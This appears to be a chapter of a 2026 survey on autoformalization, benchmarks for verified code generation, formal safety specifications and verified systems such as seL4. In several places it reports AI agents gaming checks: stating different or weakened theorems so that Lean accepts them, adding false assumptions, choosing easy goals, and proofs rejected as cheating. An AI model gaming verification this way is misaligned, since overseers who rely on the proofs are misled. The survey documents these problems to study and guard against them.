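The easiest measure is whether Lean accepts the translation as well formed, but an accepted translation can still have the wrong meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two AI judges from different companies both gave it at least 9 out of 10. The best system was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

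Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points on average, but the judges rejected the translations behind 22 of those points. An agent that keeps editing its code until Lean accepts it can end up stating a different theorem from the original.

Another way to check a translation is to prove that it and a trusted reference imply each other. But any two true statements do so trivially, because each can be proved without using the other. A test called BEq therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 183 pairs, each containing one translation that an expert had confirmed and one that the judges had accepted. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent. For the other 70, its search ended without an answer, so a failed test doesn't show that a translation is wrong.

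The reference can also be wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, an expert-written benchmark. A theorem was meant to cover both real and complex vector spaces, but ProofNet's formal version covered only complex ones. Experts corrected the error in a later benchmark. *SHADOWBENCH*'s measure replaces the single reference with a set of auxiliary theorems and checks implications in both directions. It agreed with expert judgments 98.8% of the time, but someone has to prepare the theorems for each statement.

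Researchers judge the other measures against expert review, but it is slow, and experts disagree. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time on a random sample of 59 translations. The majority of reviewers also missed at least two errors that Lean could confirm. In one, the translation had dropped a condition without which the statement is false.

Translating back into ordinary language is easier to automate. One model describes the Lean statement without seeing the original, and a judge compares the description with the original. But a model would naturally describe the faulty subtraction statement as "n minus 1 is less than n", so the judge would find no difference. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) judged three large formalizations both directly and by translating back. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 73%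 to 78% of statements.

AI judges also miss many defects when they have to identify exactly what is wrong. Feng and colleagues' benchmark has 460 translations in which experts marked every match and mismatch between the informal and formal text. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty translations. Based on their figures, it did so for about 70% of translations with one defect, but only 4.5% of those with two or more. When the researchers withheld context needed to reach a verdict, the model usually gave a definite one anyway.

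### Error rates for single statements

Translators improved so much in 2026 that errors by the judges became a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without tools and with one attempt per statement. The GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's own. A closer review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations classified only 4 as translation errors.

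This is what one would expect from an imperfect judge. Suppose a share $e$ of a system's translations are unfaithful, the judge accepts a share $m$ of the unfaithful ones, and it rejects a share $f$ of the faithful ones. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how good the translator is. That share is 79% when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% when 1% are. A benchmark with a fixed judge therefore underrates the best translators.

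The newer models' true error rate is still unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have trained on them. AI models, including Opus 5.5, also did the closer review, so Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own translations.

Translating theorem statements was at the prototype grade at the end of 2025, when anyone could run specialised translators but they often made errors. As of December 2026 it is at the deployment grade, because mathematicians rely on it whenever they have AI formalize their papers. That grade applies mainly to statements whose terms Mathlib already defines. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

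### Whole proofs and textbooks

*Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, September 2025) announced that an agent of the same name had completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number and limits the error. The mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set this formalization as a challenge in January 2024. Math, Inc., which developed Gauss, says the agent wrote most of the statements and proofs, "with targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies".

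Gauss next worked on sphere packing, the question of how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Scientific American reports that a group including Hariharan was already formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions when Math, Inc. contacted them. Gauss finished that case in February 2026 and then formalized the 24-dimensional case. Math, Inc. (2026) says that Gauss was given only the original paper for the 24-dimensional case, though it could search the literature. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the original team later threw away Gauss's code for eight dimensions and started again, still with help from AI, because cleaning it up was more trouble.

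Larger projects followed. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had about 30,000 Claude agents formalize a graduate textbook, at a cost of around $100,000. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a similar project in another proof assistant. Anthropic has explained how Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list that project's 31 contributors. People's part varied:

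| Formalization | Lines of code | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 | a few weeks | Guided the strategy and reviewed key lemmas |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | about 130,000 | two weeks | Supplied the original paper |
| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | one week | Chose the book, designed the agents' roles and revised their instructions |
| Topology textbook | 85,472 | 24 days | Corrected the model when it chose easy goals or poor methods; about 83% of the interaction was automatic |
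| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Gave occasional instructions about priorities, and changed the agents' platform after early attempts failed |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | Gave the agents a plan and directed them |

All six projects had a human proof to follow, but there wouldn't be one for the safety of a new controller. The agents did more than copy, though. In the finite groups project, they had to find a different approach after an issue emerged in a published argument.

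How hard it is to check a formal proof for faithfulness depends little on the proof's length. For Fermat's Last Theorem, software confirmed that the final statement matched the one already in Mathlib, so nobody needed to read the 13 million lines to check that. The statement about finite simple groups had no Mathlib version to match, because it relies on new definitions. Xena considers the best evidence that this statement is faithful to be that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false.

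A textbook has hundreds of statements, often with no trusted formal versions to compare them with. Gloeckle and colleagues had reviewer agents check whether their formal statements matched the book, but Meek and colleagues' AI judge still found that 253 of 1,438 (18%) differed from their source. The judge found a rate of 25% in a second project, but there it mostly compared the Lean code with the system's own descriptions, so this figure is weaker evidence of whether the statements match the textbooks. In Meek and colleagues' own formalization of a textbook on numerical analysis, which Mathlib barely covers, the rate was 42% of 95 statements. A theorem about matrices of every size became seven theorems, for sizes 1 to 7, and other statements gained extra conditions or lost parts. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because two of the researchers rechecked 20 verdicts and disagreed with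 two, both of which had rejected faithful statements.

Missing definitions also mattered in *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), a benchmark of 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote and audited the target statements, and AI agents had to build the theory needed to prove them. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on how well the agents could build missing definitions and lemmas.

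Formalizing a research paper is now cheap enough to be routine for some mathematicians. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, October 2026) describes formalizing several results in about two days each, using ordinary $200 subscriptions. One was a 145-page paper, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. The agents write the most important statements first, and Armstrong's setup then freezes them so that no agent can weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Freezing a statement doesn't help if it was wrong to begin with. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a tool that stops for the author's decision whenever a statement has more than one reading.

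Human checking hasn't kept up with the volume of formalized work. By July 2026, the economics library described in *EconCSLib* (2026) contained 24 papers and 986,391 lines of Lean. An AI judge had approved the statements, but the planned human check had not yet happened, and the project had not decided how to do it.

At the end of 2025, formalizing whole proofs was at the demonstration grade because of Gauss. In mathematics, it is now at the deployment grade. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives working mathematicians prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages and advises them to learn to read Lean even if they never write it.

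### Requirements for machines and software

Engineers often write formal requirements in temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. The requirement about the valve might become

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{high}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{open})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". In words: whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open then or later. A valve that opens a week later satisfies this. Changing $\mathbf{F}$ to $\mathbf{F}_{\le 2}$ adds a deadline of two seconds, but the valve could still close again at once, and a valve that is always open would also pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version of temporal logic for safety specifications, which would also need a number for how often the valve may fail. None of these details is in the original sentence. A perfect translator would have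 to ask for them.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, makes a similar argument about software. It gives the example of a user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or might want both 2s gone, leaving 1, 3, 4. AI now writes code faster than people can review it. Lahiri argues that tools for checking code against a specification have matured over decades, but that the specification itself is missing and only the user can say whether it is right. Lahiri therefore sees the gap between what users mean and what programs do as the main obstacle to reliable AI-generated code.

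Lahiri's evidence includes three kinds of result:

- TiCoder, an interactive tool, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, they judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it.
- Language models wrote conditions that a program's output should satisfy, based on descriptions in ordinary language. These conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects.
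- 3DGen translates the written standards for network data formats into a specialised formal language, from which another tool generates provably correct parsers, the code that reads incoming data. It has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

These results are good evidence that users should help write specifications, but weaker evidence that specification is the main obstacle everywhere. Most come from benchmark problems, and much of the work is by Lahiri and close collaborators. A prover can often verify a short, self-contained program once the specification is right, but for a neural network that controls a power grid, the proof may be just as big an obstacle as the specification.

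Translating software requirements was at the prototype grade at the end of 2025. Outside developers had used TiCoder, and 3DGen came closer to a demonstration in one narrow area. Lahiri's survey lists side effects, changing code and complex dependencies as open problems, so it gives no reason to raise the grade for 2026. The valve would also need a world model of the pressure, the sensors and their faults, so success with software is little evidence of success there.

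### Safety specifications and harm

Hand-written specifications of limited properties (S3) were already at the deployment grade before 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers of automatic controllers routinely write such specifications. They may require a robot to avoid collisions, a drone to stay within a safe region, or software in a medical device to behave in a certain way. The written principles that developers use to train chatbots are at S2, because a black-box AI interprets them.

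The evidence is much thinner higher up:

- S4 exists in research. Some logics let a formula call on a neural network to decide, for example, whether an object is a pedestrian. A proof in such a logic is only as good as the network's judgment.
- S5 needs human auditors for every part of a specification that AI has composed. AI can already write large sets of definitions, but *EconCSLib* shows how easily the human audit falls behind, even in mathematics.
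- For S6, comprehensive hand-written specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm by Beckers and others as partial attempts.
- S7 is an ideal, and the position paper offers no example of it.

In narrow settings, engineers can replace harm with something easier to define. For a car, they can count collisions, and for a DNA synthesiser, they can list forbidden pathogens. Specifying the whole system instead of each component also helps. Engineers can require that a car doesn't hit pedestrians, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

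Formally specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they'd need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Formal substitutes for harm tend to fail when an AI system optimizes strongly for them, because it may find ways to satisfy them that still hurt people. Learning the specification from human behaviour has a similar weakness, since even unlimited data usually fit more than one account of what people want.

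The usual measures of faithfulness are also less useful here, because there is no trusted reference for a definition of harm and experts may disagree about the concept itself. Failed proofs are also less likely to expose mistakes. A mathematician who misstates a theorem often finds that it can't be proved, whereas a safety specification that leaves out some kinds of harm is easier to satisfy, so the proof is more likely to succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases that satisfy one candidate specification but not another. TiCoder does this with programs. For safety specifications, people would have to judge the cases, and some would be matters for public debate.

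Specifications of particular harms are therefore deployed in S3. Harm in general has theoretical definitions, but neither the position paper nor Lahiri's survey describes a general specification that a verifier could use. On that evidence, a general specification hasn't reached even the benchmark grade.

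## Benchmarks for writing code together with its proof

In verified code generation, a machine writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. Guaranteed-safe AI needs this for the software around an AI system, such as the proof checker and the backup controller. Since 2024, researchers have mostly measured this ability on collections of small programming problems.

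### Specification, program and proof

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition says which inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition says how the output must relate to the input. For a program that removes the item at position k from a list, the precondition is that position k exists. The postcondition is that the new list is one item shorter, with the items before k unchanged and each later item one place earlier. The proof must show that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

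A proof is worth little if the specification says too little. Suppose the specification of a sorting program says only that the output is in order, with no number smaller than the one before it:

`∀ xs, Sorted (sort xs)`

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof is very short, and the checker is right to accept it. An extra clause could require the output to be as long as the input, but then the program could return a row of zeros. If every output item must also occur in the input, the program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The usual solution is to require the output to be a permutation of the input, so that each number occurs equally often in both:

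`∀ xs, Sorted (sort xs) ∧ Perm (sort xs) xs`

Each list of numbers now has exactly one correct output. The specification still doesn't limit the program's running time. A program could meet it by trying every ordering until it found a sorted one, and a list of 20 different numbers has more than two quintillion orderings.

### Solver-backed languages and Lean

Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus is a verification tool for Rust. With both, programmers write the specification next to the code. The verifier turns the code and specification into logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove.

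The solver often needs hints, and the most important kind is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on each pass through a loop. For example, if a loop finds the largest number in a list, a suitable invariant is that the number it has stored is the largest of those examined so far. The solver checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the postcondition at the end. These checks are fairly easy to automate, but finding the invariant is harder.

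*Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) describes ten verified programs. On average, they needed 1.14 times as much text for specification and verification as for ordinary code and tests, but the effort of writing hints for the verifier was hard to predict.

In Lean, the author has to write out much more of the argument than in Dafny or Verus, for example by splitting it into cases or using induction. But Lean shows which goals remain after each step, so a model can find where a proof went wrong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that solvers handle only some kinds of problem and give little explanation when they fail. Lean users also have to trust less code, because Lean's kernel is much smaller than Dafny's solver. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the difference as a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus and a "search barrier"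 in Lean.

### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for measuring progress. It contains 782 verified Dafny programs, most of them from GitHub, with the hints that help Dafny verify them removed. A model receives a program and its specification, and has to add enough hints for Dafny to verify the program. The model may not change the specification or switch off any checks. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on 68% of the programs within ten attempts. But Dafny could verify 26.9% without any hints. The model's success rate on the programs that needed hints was therefore about 56%, assuming that it succeeded on all the others.

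In FVAPPS, the model has to write the program as well as prove theorems about it. *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which turns coding-interview puzzles into 4,715 Lean problems. Each has an English description, a function's name and types, and usually a handful of theorems about the function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the theorems, and 1,083 of the problems passed all the automatic quality checks. In a sample of about 100 problems with 406 theorems, Sonnet proved 30% of the theorems and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. A person who spent ten hours on one problem wrote the function but none of the proofs.

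CLEVER also tests whether a model can write the specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, wrote formal specifications by hand for 161 standard programming exercises, at about 25 minutes each plus 15 minutes of review. Starting from an English description, the model has to:

1. write a formal specification;
2. prove that it is equivalent to the reference specification, which the model didn't see when writing its own;
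3. write a program;
4. prove that the program meets the reference specification.

The model succeeds only if Lean accepts both proofs. In the original tests, it had ten minutes, and the only problem any approach completed was to add two integers.

Thakur and colleagues also tried to avoid specifications that reveal the program. If a specification defines the Fibonacci numbers by an algorithm for computing them, a model can copy the algorithm, and the proof is trivial. They therefore wrote specifications as logical relations that Lean can't run directly.

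VERINA has 189 Lean tasks and tests the three skills both separately and together. Tests judge the programs, and Lean judges the proofs. To judge a specification, the evaluator compares it with a reference. Let $P$ be the reference precondition, $Q$ the reference postcondition and $\hat Q$ the model's postcondition, for input $x$ and output $y$. The model's version is sound if

$$\forall x,y.\quad P(x)\wedge \hat Q(x,y)\Rightarrow Q(x,y)$$

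which means that it allows only correct outputs. It is complete if the same holds with $Q$ and $\hat Q$ swapped, so that it allows every correct output. The sorting specification without the permutation clause is complete but unsound. An automatic prover tries to settle each question, and the evaluator falls back on tests if the prover fails.

With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 correctly wrote 72.6% of the programs, 52.3% of the specifications and 4.9% of the proofs. The best score on all three parts together was 3.2%.

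*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection, with 12,504 formal specifications. It was built partly by having language models translate earlier benchmarks between Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model being tested receives a formal specification and writes the program and proof together, so it can change the program to make the proof easier. Nine models each had five attempts on most tasks. Between them, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

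### Scores since then

Bursuc and colleagues also retested DafnyBench and FVAPPS. On DafnyBench, Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89% of the programs, and 96% were verified by at least one model. On FVAPPS, GPT-5 solved 38% of 4,006 whole problems.

Results have changed most on VERINA's proof task. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 3 December 2025) reported that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, had proved 160 of the 189 statements that a program meets its specification and had shown that another 23 were false. The 96.8% includes both. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives an example of a false statement, about a program that has to find the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification mishandled ties, and Aristotle found that the program violated it on the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, where 4 and 1 both appear twice.

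In *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026), Logical Intelligence reported a score of 100% for its own agent and said that VERINA's developers had confirmed it. *Eureka*, by Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), then reported results from their public service, which runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for the task. The service proved 188 of the 189 statements and refuted the last, at an average price of about 6 cents per task. Aristotle had left only 166 statements unrefuted, so it and Eureka can't have worked on identical statements. The most likely explanation is that someone had corrected the benchmark in between.

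Eureka also wrote and verified programs for all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a newer benchmark of classical algorithms. NTP4VC, another newer benchmark, contains 600 logical conditions taken from existing verification projects. Eureka proved 585 of them and refuted 9. Earlier general models and specialised provers had proved at most 3% of the set.

Much of the improvement comes from letting a model work as an agent. Eureka's agent can test and revise its proof over thousands of turns. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved work. On AlgoVeri, the first run solved 86% of the tasks and restarts solved the rest.

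*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents also proved every theorem in VeriContest, a Rust benchmark whose creators had found that proofs were the main obstacle. The proofs, written in Lean, took a median of three minutes and cost about a dollar each.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on CLEVER. The best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems under CLEVER's own rules, but with more time and better tools than in the original test.

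| Benchmark | What the model supplies | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Hints for the solver | 68% (2024) | 89% (2025) |
| FVAPPS | Program and proofs | 30% of sampled theorems (2025) | 38% of whole problems (2025) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and two proofs | 1 of 161 (2025) | 59 of 161 (2026) |
| VERINA | Proof only | 4.9% (2025) | 188 of 189 (2026) |
| Vericoding, Lean tasks | Program and proof | 18% (2025) | – |

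The table gives scores for single systems.

### Why success rates differ

In the vericoding results, models succeeded three times as often in Dafny as in Lean, but these rates are a misleading measure of how much easier Dafny is. The tasks differ between languages, and a quarter of the Lean tasks used a very new feature that the models hardly knew. The models solved only 7.6% of those tasks. Without them, the Lean rate would have been about 33%.

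A large gap remains even on tasks from a single source. On those taken from VERINA, at least one model succeeded on 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- Dafny uses ordinary mathematical numbers. A Verus proof also has to deal with the computer's limited number sizes, for example by ruling out sums that are too large to store.
- Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have seen less of it, and automatic translation into it often introduced mistakes.
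- Models had mostly practised Lean on mathematics.
- A person writing Lean sees the state of the proof continually, but the models saw it only five times per task.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) allows a fairer comparison by giving the same 77 algorithms equivalent specifications in all three languages. Eureka has since solved all 77 in Lean, so the earlier gap probably had more to do with training and tools than with Lean itself.

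Success rates also depend on how many parts the model has to supply. If o3's three VERINA scores were independent, it would get all three right only about 2% of the time, close to the 3.2% that the best models achieved. In CLEVER's original tests, models often succeeded at the specification and the program on different problems. One system proved 14 programs correct and matched two specifications, but completed only one problem.

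Proofs were the main obstacle in 2025, but on CLEVER it is now matching the reference specification. Sosso and colleagues also let the agents prove programs against specifications the agents had written. The Claude agent produced a reasonable specification and a verified program for 151 of 157 problems, not counting four that had other defects. But only 60 of those 151 specifications were provably equivalent to the reference. The agents judged which specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

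Some mismatches come from ambiguous descriptions. A description may not specify, for example, what a function should return for an empty list, and CLEVER accepts only one of the defensible readings. Asking Claude for several readings of each description helped very little.

### Whole repositories

Most of these tasks involve a single function, but real software consists of many files that depend on one another. Newer benchmarks are meant to reflect this. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes proof tasks from open-source Lean projects. The model receives the program, the specification and the surrounding definitions, and writes only the proof.

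A 100-task subset was useful for less than a year. By May 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved 94 of the tasks, compared with 69 for Aristotle. By October, agents described in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) had solved all 100. Results depended heavily on the software that connected the model to its tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks with one setup and 67 with another.

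Writing a program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 real repositories converted into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One simple specification, from a banking example, requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes for each repository and had to prove every specification to complete it.

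The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 repositories when it wrote both the programs and the proofs, and 25 when it was given the programs. For ten repositories, no agent succeeded in either setting.

The same agent proved 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures were concentrated in certain repositories. If they had been spread at random, it would almost never have completed an average repository, which has 63 specifications. Ye, Lou and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants. Successful agents built libraries of intermediate results and reused them. In 80 of the 82 successful runs, at least two specifications shared a result.

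Letting agents write the program sometimes helped. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents had proved only 201 with the original programs. In other cases, letting agents write the program made the results worse, because changing one function broke proofs elsewhere.

Vero's results probably understate what agents can do now. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any of the models tested, and the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. However, Vero leaves out programs that run many processes at once, and doesn't test whether agents can keep proofs valid as software changes. *P³* (2026) presents another benchmark, Lean4Commit0, in which models write programs and proofs for code from GitHub libraries.

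### How much the scores can show

The most obvious limitation of these benchmarks is that their programs are small. Half of VERINA's reference programs have nine lines or fewer, and the longest has 38. Bursuc and colleagues say that their tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines. VERINA acknowledges that simple, separate problems don't represent large verification projects.

Most of the benchmarks also supply the formal specification. Loughridge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of DafnyBench and call turning ordinary language into specifications a crucial skill that it doesn't test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that discusses the improved DafnyBench scores, adds that the benchmark doesn't fully test repairing specifications or building proofs within a repository.

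The specifications that benchmarks supply are often flawed. One FVAPPS problem requires a program to find the lowest cost of winning every vote in an election where a candidate can buy votes or win them through the influence of other voters. Thakur and colleagues show that a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems in the specification. One theorem requires only that the cost be at least 0, which is true of every natural number. The others set an upper limit and cover two special cases where the answer is 0.

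In a sample of successful solutions to their own benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. They say these are still valid tasks, just not the intended ones. That is reasonable for measuring skill at proving things, but a solution to the wrong task is no evidence that a model can produce useful software. They also deliberately kept some defective specifications so that others could practise repairing them, and reported FVAPPS separately because its specifications are weaker. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a later test that left out six of the benchmark's nine groups of Lean tasks because of their specifications.

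Humans prepared CLEVER carefully, but Sosso and colleagues found faulty reference specifications in 80 of its 161 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding and is correcting the benchmark.

In 21 problems, the specification was based on a misreading of the English description. In 15, it had "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose a specification should require that if a list isn't empty, then the result is its largest item. If it instead requires that the list isn't empty *and* the result is its largest item, no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

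Other faulty specifications were too weak, and agents could prove programs correct against them. The Claude agent proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, but 34 of these programs were for problems with faulty specifications. About a third of these valid proofs therefore didn't establish the intended property.

CLEVER's test of whether two specifications are equivalent also has a loophole. It requires a proof that, for every program $f$,

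$$\big(\forall x.\ P(f,x)\big)\leftrightarrow\big(\forall x.\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are now the two specifications and $x$ is the input. If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every $f$. The equivalence is then true even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring an example of a program that satisfies each one.

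Vero lets an agent submit a formal proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't catch specifications that are too weak. The sorting specification without the permutation clause would pass, because a program can easily satisfy it.

A checker may also accept a proof only because the model added a false assumption, left a gap or changed the statement it was supposed to prove. All the main benchmarks have some protection against this, but some are stricter than others. With Anthropic's Opus 5, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* solved all 100 VeriSoftBench tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 after a stricter check on which axioms the proofs used. In Vero, automatic checks rejected 14% of the best agent's unproved specifications as cheating. Eureka checks every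 proof with Comparator to guard against false assumptions, gaps and changed statements.

Models may have seen some of the answers during training. DafnyBench's programs had been on GitHub since 2023 or earlier, and Loughridge and colleagues name contamination as a significant limitation. VERINA's Lean programs are new, but they cover familiar exercises. Vero argues that it largely avoids the problem because no Lean solutions were public. Some risk remains, because thirteen of its repositories come from projects already written in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and a model could have learned the ideas behind the proofs from those. The paper on the VeriContest solution makes a similar argument about its Lean proofs, but can't rule out contamination in a separate test that used Verus.

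Few of the benchmarks measure speed. *AxDafny* (2026) introduces one that converts each program to Python after Dafny has verified it, then runs it under time limits. Verification can also help make programs faster, because a proof can show that a quicker version always gives the same result. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents found proven improvements for 156 of VERINA's 189 programs. The median speed-up was only about 12%, but some programs gained much more.

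At the end of 2025, proving that a supplied program meets its specification was at the prototype grade, because anyone could sign up to use the version of Aristotle that Harmonic had tested on VERINA. Writing the program and proof together was at the benchmark grade. It is now at the prototype grade too, because Eureka accepts a specification with gaps for the program and proof, and its code is open source. Eureka's hosted service, however, is still an early version for approved users.

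Almost all the evidence for how well these tools work still comes from benchmarks. This includes the gains on DafnyBench, FVAPPS, CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri, and all the results for whole repositories. The developers who solved VeriContest also verify Rust code for customers, and for that work they have to write the specifications from scratch. They say they don't yet know how much of their benchmark success will carry over.

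## Verified software in real systems

A benchmark task is over once the checker accepts a proof about a small program that nobody will edit again. Software that people rely on is harder to verify for several reasons:

- Size. Even a minimal operating-system core has thousands of lines, and a single library can have more than 100,000.
- Concurrency. When several processes share memory, their steps can mix in an enormous number of orders, and the proof has to hold for all of them.
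- Change. Developers keep editing the code, and an edit in one place can break proofs elsewhere.
- Unverified parts. Verified code calls libraries, reads files and runs on an operating system that may have no proofs at all.
- Hardware. A proof about a program assumes that the processor and memory behave as modelled.

### Before AI: seL4 and HACMS

The usual reference point is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges, and it controls memory and passes messages between programs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that proved seL4 correct, dates the completed proof to 2009 in *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. The group reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It did not cover the assembly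 or the code that starts the machine.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that designing and writing the kernel took 2 person-years, proving it correct took 11 and improving the tools took 9. Verification therefore took about ten times as much work as the kernel itself. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, after earlier use had uncovered 16. The kernel's developers have since extended the proof to compiled machine code, security properties and more types of processor.

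CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program, took three person-years of work. Researchers and PhD students wrote HACL\*, a cryptographic library, over many years. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly (Bhargavan, 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). Firefox and Linux use some of that code.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such software could withstand attackers. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a Red Team of professional penetration testers tried to break in. In each round that Fisher and colleagues describe, the testers had six weeks and all the documentation and source code. They could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

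- Before the rebuild, the Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They cut a flying quadcopter off from its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.
- In the first phase, engineers gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The Red Team couldn't break in.
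- In the second phase, seL4 separated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The Red Team received administrator access to the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application in mid-flight but couldn't break out or disturb the flying. Boeing's unmanned helicopter, which had a similar design, also held out.
- In the third phase, engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its zone.

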